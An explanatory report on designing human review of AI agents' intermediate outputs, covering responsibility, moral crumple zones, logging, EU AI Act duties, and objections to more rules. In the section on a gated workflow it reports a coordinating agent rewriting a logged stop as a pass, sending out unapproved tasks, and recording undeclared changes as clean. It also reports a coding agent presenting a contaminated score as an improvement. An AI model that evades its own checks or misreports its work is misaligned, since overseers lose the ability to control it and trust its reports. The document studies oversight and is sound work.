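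Jiang and Naumov prove that in a process with *n* parties, somebody is always responsible at some order up to *n* if the group could have avoided the outcome. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves in a different model that, once agents are autonomous enough, some outcomes have no party who can bear meaningful responsibility. The results are compatible because they use different definitions of responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* requires a party to have had enough knowledge and influence, while Jiang and Naumov require only that a suitable action was available.

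This difference matters for the manager in the cost report. Under Jiang and Naumov's definition, a manager who can reject reports is responsible for every wrong report that goes out, because rejecting the report would have guaranteed that it was not sent. The research agent is not responsible, since later agents could have made mistakes even with a correct figure. The definition is useful for finding gaps, but it would be a poor guide to blame. A manager without the accounts could guarantee that no wrong report went out only by rejecting every report.

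### Blaming the person who signs off

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people are blamed for failures they could not control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame.

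The operators made the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it. But they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room, and the plant's managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks. The blame was misplaced because it left out people who had more control over those conditions.

Staff can take the blame for an AI system's errors. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for not noticing that a medical chatbot recommended unsuitable medicines.

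There is some experimental evidence that people tend to shift responsibility towards humans. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 participants. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The descriptions did not indicate which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI system than to one whose teammate was another person.

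Participants held the human more responsible than the AI system even when they imagined themselves as the human. Nyilasy and colleagues found that this was linked to a belief that the AI system had less autonomy. The cases were imagined, and the human and the AI system did the same work, so the size of the effect may be different for a manager who reviews a finished report. Holding the human more responsible isn't necessarily an error, since a person can usually question an AI system's work. The danger is that people will make this judgement without asking whether the person was able to question it.

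*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that people accountable for an outcome need discretion as well as exposure to punishment, and that people in a moral crumple zone have only the exposure. For the manager, discretion would include the power to reject the report, enough time to check it and access to the accounts.

By this test, a manager who had the accounts and the time to review the report but approved it unread deserves some blame. A manager is in a moral crumple zone if the approval screen showed only the report and the manager could neither get the accounts nor refuse to sign.

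Audita would not necessarily protect the manager who had no access to the accounts. Du and Chen prove that it never finds a party culpable if that party has met its duties. But if the registered duty was to compare the report with the accounts, the manager breached it, even though nobody could have met it without the accounts. It would be fairer to give someone else a duty to provide the accounts, and to apply the manager's duty only once the manager had received them. Audita also allows a standard based on what a reasonable agent would do, which might excuse the manager, but somebody has to define that standard in advance.

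The approval record is unlikely to show whether the manager was careless or had no way to check. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) proposes detailed records for automated decisions but acknowledges that they can't show whether a human's intervention was substantive or ceremonial.

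## What should a review policy for intermediate outputs contain?

If the investment firm's only rule is "review reports carefully", nobody can say afterwards whether the manager who approved the cost report skipped a required check or did everything the firm asked. A review policy should settle this before a failure. It needs to specify:

- which outputs someone must check, and before which step
- who checks them
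- what evidence the reviewer must compare them with
- whether the reviewer can stop the work or send it back
- what record the reviewer must leave.

### Turning the list into a rule

Few firms have the resources to check every intermediate output, so it makes sense to start with those that have a right answer and that many later steps use. In the cost report, those are the figures the research agent takes from the accounts.

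The reviewer needs the authority to approve the work, not just access to the approval button. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, give an invented example in which a junior underwriter approves insurance for property worth $8.2 million. The software allows this, but the insurer's rules require a senior underwriter at that value. The example also shows why a policy should name the evidence the reviewer must check. A program had recorded three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines, but the junior underwriter relied on an agent's summary that described them as "one material issue".

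Approvals can also go out of date. In another of their examples, an agent may approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one of $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the payout now needs senior review. Bhadane and colleagues propose software that records the facts behind each approval and withdraws permission to act if one of them changes. In a scripted test of 42 cases, it held back 14 actions with outdated approvals and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so the test doesn't show that the software is better than repeating the check before payment.

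A rule for the cost report might read:

> The research agent must give the page and line of the accounts for every figure for revenue or total operating costs. Before the analyst agent uses a figure, the fact-checker opens the page and types in the number printed there. The screen shows the research agent's figure only after the fact-checker has done this. If the two numbers differ, or the fact-checker cannot read the page, the pipeline stops and the figure goes back to the research agent. The system saves both numbers, the page, the decision, the time and the fact-checker's name. If the figure or the accounts change, the fact-checker repeats the check. The writing agent must give a source for every explanation, and the manager deletes any explanation that has none. No fact-checker reviews more than 20 reports a day. The head of research owns this rule, appoints the fact-checkers, and pauses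 new reports if none is available.

The fact-checker types the number first to limit automation bias. Defining costs prevents the agent and the fact-checker from both choosing the wrong line. The limit of 20 assumes each report takes six minutes and a fact-checker has two hours a day for this work.

### Who answers for an agent

A review policy should let an investigator answer two questions that the framework proposed by Reid and colleagues separates: which agent caused an outcome (causal attribution), and which person or organisation authorised that agent (principal attribution).

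A firm can identify which agent made an error and still not know who was responsible for that agent. Its logs might show that the research agent misread the accounts, but the agent may have run under a login that three teams share. The same problem arises when an agent works for several people and nobody records whose task it was doing, or when the firm never linked the agent to an owner.

Reid and colleagues recommend logging the whole chain, including each agent's actions, handoffs, intermediate outputs and relevant context, to make both kinds of attribution possible. Each running copy of an agent should have its own identifier, linked to a named owner. They also suggest logging how an agent interpreted its input, which could help show where an invented claim began.

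One recommendation is that firms assign accountability in advance, for example to a system's owner or the person with authority to approve its work. Otherwise, a firm would have to find a culprit before it knew who should respond, and some failures have no single decisive step. Assigning accountability doesn't settle who deserves blame, because an owner can be responsible for investigating and repairing a failure that nobody could have prevented.

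### Limits and tests for reviewers

Much of the framework concerns the reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend that a firm set a maximum workload for each reviewer and risk level. The firm should also track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often they overrule the agents. If the workload exceeds the maximum, the firm has to slow the pipeline down, pause less important agents, or add reviewers.

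Automatic rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, while people review actions that are unusual, uncertain, irreversible or likely to have a large impact. Reviewers also need to be able to stop an agent, pause the workflow or undo an action. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people, partly so that reviewers keep the skills to judge the agents' work.

A firm can test reviewers by adding known errors to their normal workload and counting how many they catch. It must remove these errors before anyone uses the work. It can also have someone review past cases with plenty of time and compare the result with what reviewers catch at their usual pace.

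A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a fact-checker catches 15 of 20 planted errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The firm could conclude that the fact-checker is doing some checking, but it couldn't tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

The evidence behind these controls is uneven, and the strongest of it comes from experiments that earlier sections describe.

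| Control | Basis |
|---|---|
| Checking figures before later agents use them | Measured. It removed most planted errors for Singh and Pawar, whose checks had the correct figures. |
| Logging what each agent received | Measured. It made the faulty step easier to find for Chen, Wang and colleagues. |
| Structured, recorded handoffs | Measured. Barrak's pipelines were usually more accurate with them. |
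| Choosing what to check by risk | Measured in a small test. Acharya and colleagues needed fewer checks but found no clear overall saving. |
| Limiting reviewers' workload | Judgement, supported by research on fatigue and other kinds of automation. |
| Testing reviewers with planted errors | Judgement. Reid and colleagues cite no trial of it. |
| Assigning accountability in advance | Judgement. |

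Controls based on judgement are still reasonable. A workload limit needs little proof when a reviewer must check 100 reports in an hour. But nobody has shown what the right limit is, so a firm should treat its first limit as a guess and adjust it.

### Records of approval and records of checking

Even a firm with a clear rule may be unable to show that anyone followed it. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) looked for such evidence in software development, where agents now write code and propose changes to shared programs. The 121 items they collected, 107 of them distinct documents, covered four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's controls on code changes, and the legal terms of seven providers.

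They then divided the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, proposing it, running automatic checks, reviewing it, approving it, merging it into the shared program and deploying the result. For each tool and event, they recorded who may act, who acted, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

Several providers' terms make the user responsible for checking the agent's output. But Farrag and Saber found no documented record that anyone had done so in any of the 36 combinations of tool and event. The records show that somebody approved or merged a change. GitHub's audit log entry for a submitted review has no field for what the reviewer examined, or for whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented on it. The log keeps these entries for 180 days.

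Requiring an approval doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the output. By default, GitHub won't run certain automatic processes on its agent's code until a person clicks a button, but that person can click it without reading the code. Most such requirements are also optional. Of the 15 mechanisms that hold up work until a check takes place, 13 are off by default or let users turn them off or bypass them.

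Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, but one of its products can itself assess a proposed change and approve it if the risk is below a level the user has set. Nothing in the documented records distinguishes the content of such an approval from that of a person's.

These findings concern what companies publish, so they don't show how carefully developers review code. It is also easy to miss something in so many documents. Farrag and Saber originally claimed that eight specific things were undocumented, and later readers refuted five of those claims. The broader finding about missing records held up when another reader checked the tools' documentation.

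The sample rule is meant to avoid this problem by requiring the fact-checker to enter the number from the accounts. A record with "63" next to the agent's "71" is much better evidence of a check than a ticked box. It isn't proof, since the fact-checker could have copied the number from somewhere else. The method also works only when the check has a short answer. For a contract, the policy could instead require the reviewer to quote the clause that permits or forbids something.

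### A workflow with a gate at every stage

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a much stricter design that they had built for Claude Code. In six stages, the agents record a decision, write a specification, make a plan, break it into tasks, carry out the tasks and archive the results. The user has to approve the output of each stage before the next one begins, and a reviewing agent checks that output against a fixed list of defects for the stage.

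During the fifth stage, a coordinating agent gives each task to a separate agent, along with a list of the files it may change. After each block of tasks, the coordinating agent compares the files in the project folder with an inventory taken at the start of the session. If it finds a change that no task declared, it is supposed to stop.

Abdo and Brom examined the logs of nine pieces of work, including software, books and their own paper. The coordinating agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a program that synchronised files with the cloud, and three from changes the coordinating agent made at the users' request or with their permission. One came from a test that rebuilt some files, and only one from an agent carrying out a task.

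The check stopped work in 4 of the 11 cases. After two of those stops, the users told the agent to continue without asking at each step. In another case, the coordinating agent logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, so the record of the stop remained, but the work continued.

The coordinating agent could do this because it ran the checks, judged the results and kept the log. Almost all the controls were instructions to the model they were meant to restrain. The reviewing agent could report a problem but not block anything. It once warned that nobody had approved four new tasks. Within two minutes, the coordinating agent edited the tasks and sent them out without asking the users.

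By the workflow's own account, the check can't detect changes outside the project folder. Abdo and Brom add that it can miss later unauthorised changes to a file that a task has already declared, because it compares everything with the start of the session. The 11 cases are also an undercount, because the coordinating agent recorded some undeclared changes as clean and sometimes took a new inventory that included them.

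The study had no comparison without the gates, so it can't show how many errors they prevented. The workflow's designers, who were also its only users, wrote the study. It still gives a good reason to have ordinary software run the checks and enforce the stops, as Abdo and Brom suggest but haven't tested. In the cost report, the pipeline's software should hold back the $71 million figure until the fact-checker approves it, because an instruction telling the analyst agent to wait would be a much weaker safeguard.

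### Reviews that start when something changes

A fixed review gate suits work with predictable stages, but on a long task an agent may make an important choice at any time, and a person can't approve every action. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that starts a review when certain events occur.

The first review takes place after the agent has read a plan and before it carries the plan out. The agent looks for important choices that the plan leaves open and asks the user about them. Two more reviews can take place before the agent reports its results:

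- If a tool failed or the agent changed its approach, it checks whether the change needs further tests, disclosure or the user's approval.
- If the agent carried out a plan, made 10 tool calls or worked for 5 minutes, it checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

The agent has to inspect the underlying code, data or records during these reviews, and can't rely on a summary or a successful test. It can reuse an earlier review if the evidence hasn't changed.

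The researchers ran Codex on five research tasks, once with the system and once without it. In one task, an agent had to choose the best version of a program that sorts items into categories. One version got 90 of 120 test items right, compared with 86 for the original, but eight of the 80 extra examples it had learned from were altered copies of test items, so the score was not a fair measure of improvement. Codex delivered this version as an improvement when it worked without the reviews. With the reviews, it traced the examples to their source, told the user what it had found and kept the original.

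The reviews also helped in the other four tasks, but the researchers adapted all five tasks from known problems and ran each version only once. The results show that such reviews can work, but not how often they would help in ordinary use.

A larger test shows why frequent warnings could become a burden. Three models read records of 100 real coding sessions and decided whether the agent had made a choice that the user should know about. The agent had made such a choice in half of them. The table shows the models' results with the researchers' method of organising the evidence.

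| Model | Warned when it should have | Warned when it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

Suppose only 10 in 100 sessions contain such a choice. GPT-5.6 Luna would catch about nine of them but raise about 76 false alarms. GLM-5.3 would raise only 14 false alarms but miss nearly half of the important choices. Before a firm uses a model to select what people review, it has to decide whether a missed choice or a false alarm is worse.

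Better access to evidence would not fix all of this. In a related test on the same kind of records, the models had to identify the choice that mattered most, and whenever they failed, they had been given the relevant evidence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These must include events that help people identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use.

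Farrag and Saber summarise two other articles on oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those organisations must also keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a set of draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP.

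None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays to the technical standards that companies need to comply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers the part of the Act that contains all three articles.

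The articles on logs and oversight don't mention intermediate outputs or require anyone to check one agent's work before another uses it. They may still apply to some handoffs indirectly. If an agent in a recruitment pipeline wrongly recorded that an applicant had no degree, that error could be an event relevant to identifying a risk, in which case the system would have to be capable of logging it. A person also can't oversee such a pipeline effectively without seeing some of what happens inside it. It is unclear how much detail this requires, but the delayed standards may help settle it.

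Many pipelines will fall outside these duties. Farrag and Saber point out that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk, and the same is probably true of an agent that summarises a company's costs. A firm that wants someone to check the $71 million figure will therefore have to require the check in its own policy.

### The case against more rules

The simplest objection to review is that it causes delay. A fact-checker who needs six minutes for each report is far slower than the agents, and a report that arrives in the evening may wait until morning. Approval can also hold up whole projects. Reid and colleagues say that many agent systems never get beyond the experimental stage, because the people who assess risk won't approve behaviour they can't predict.

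Some of this delay is avoidable. The pipeline could draft the cost report while the fact-checker compares the figures, and hold only the finished report until the check is complete. If a figure turned out to be wrong, the agents would start again from the corrected one, which they could do quickly. This would be unsafe if a later agent could send an email, make a payment or write to a shared memory before the check was complete.

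Firms can also cut repeated reviews, though they may miss some serious problems. In three of Abdo and Brom's projects, the reviewing agent reviewed work again 51 times when the workflow didn't call for it. Thirty of these reviews followed a report with no serious problems, and these 30 accounted for about half of all the text the agent processed. But six of them found a serious problem, possibly because the work had changed in the meantime.

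A second objection is that people who have to approve everything will stop reading what they approve. The users who told their agent to proceed without asking had designed the approval gates themselves, so other users will probably be no more patient. A rule that produces unread approvals may be worse than no rule, because later readers will assume that someone checked the output, and the person who approved it may take the blame.

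This is a good argument against asking for many approvals, but a weaker one against asking for a few specific ones. Most of the stops that annoyed Abdo and Brom's users came from harmless changes by a file-synchronising program, which a better check could have ignored. A firm can also plant errors to find out whether its reviewers are still reading, and reduce their workload if they are not.

The third objection is that nobody will read the records. Abdo and Brom's logs contain 430 notes about things agents noticed but did not fix. In one project, an agent noted in four tasks that the text of a chapter never referred to two of its figures. The coordinating agent copied each note into the log, but nobody acted until the authors noticed the problem while reading the chapter.

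Logs can be useful after a failure even if nobody reads them every day. Abdo and Brom discovered the attempt to rewrite a stop as a pass only because the records survived. The policy should keep most records for investigations, but send notes about unsolved problems straight to a named person with a deadline. Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a few finished jobs from the records, which would show whether the logs are usable before the firm needs them.

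Rules also tend to accumulate, so a policy should specify when to drop a check. Suppose the fact-checker examines 300 figures and finds no errors. The check probably catches errors in fewer than 1% of figures, since a higher rate would make this result unlikely. If each wrong figure causes an average loss of $400, the check is probably worth less than $4 per figure, and a firm that pays more than this could check a sample instead. Before relying on that calculation, the firm should plant some errors to test whether the fact-checker is still looking for them.
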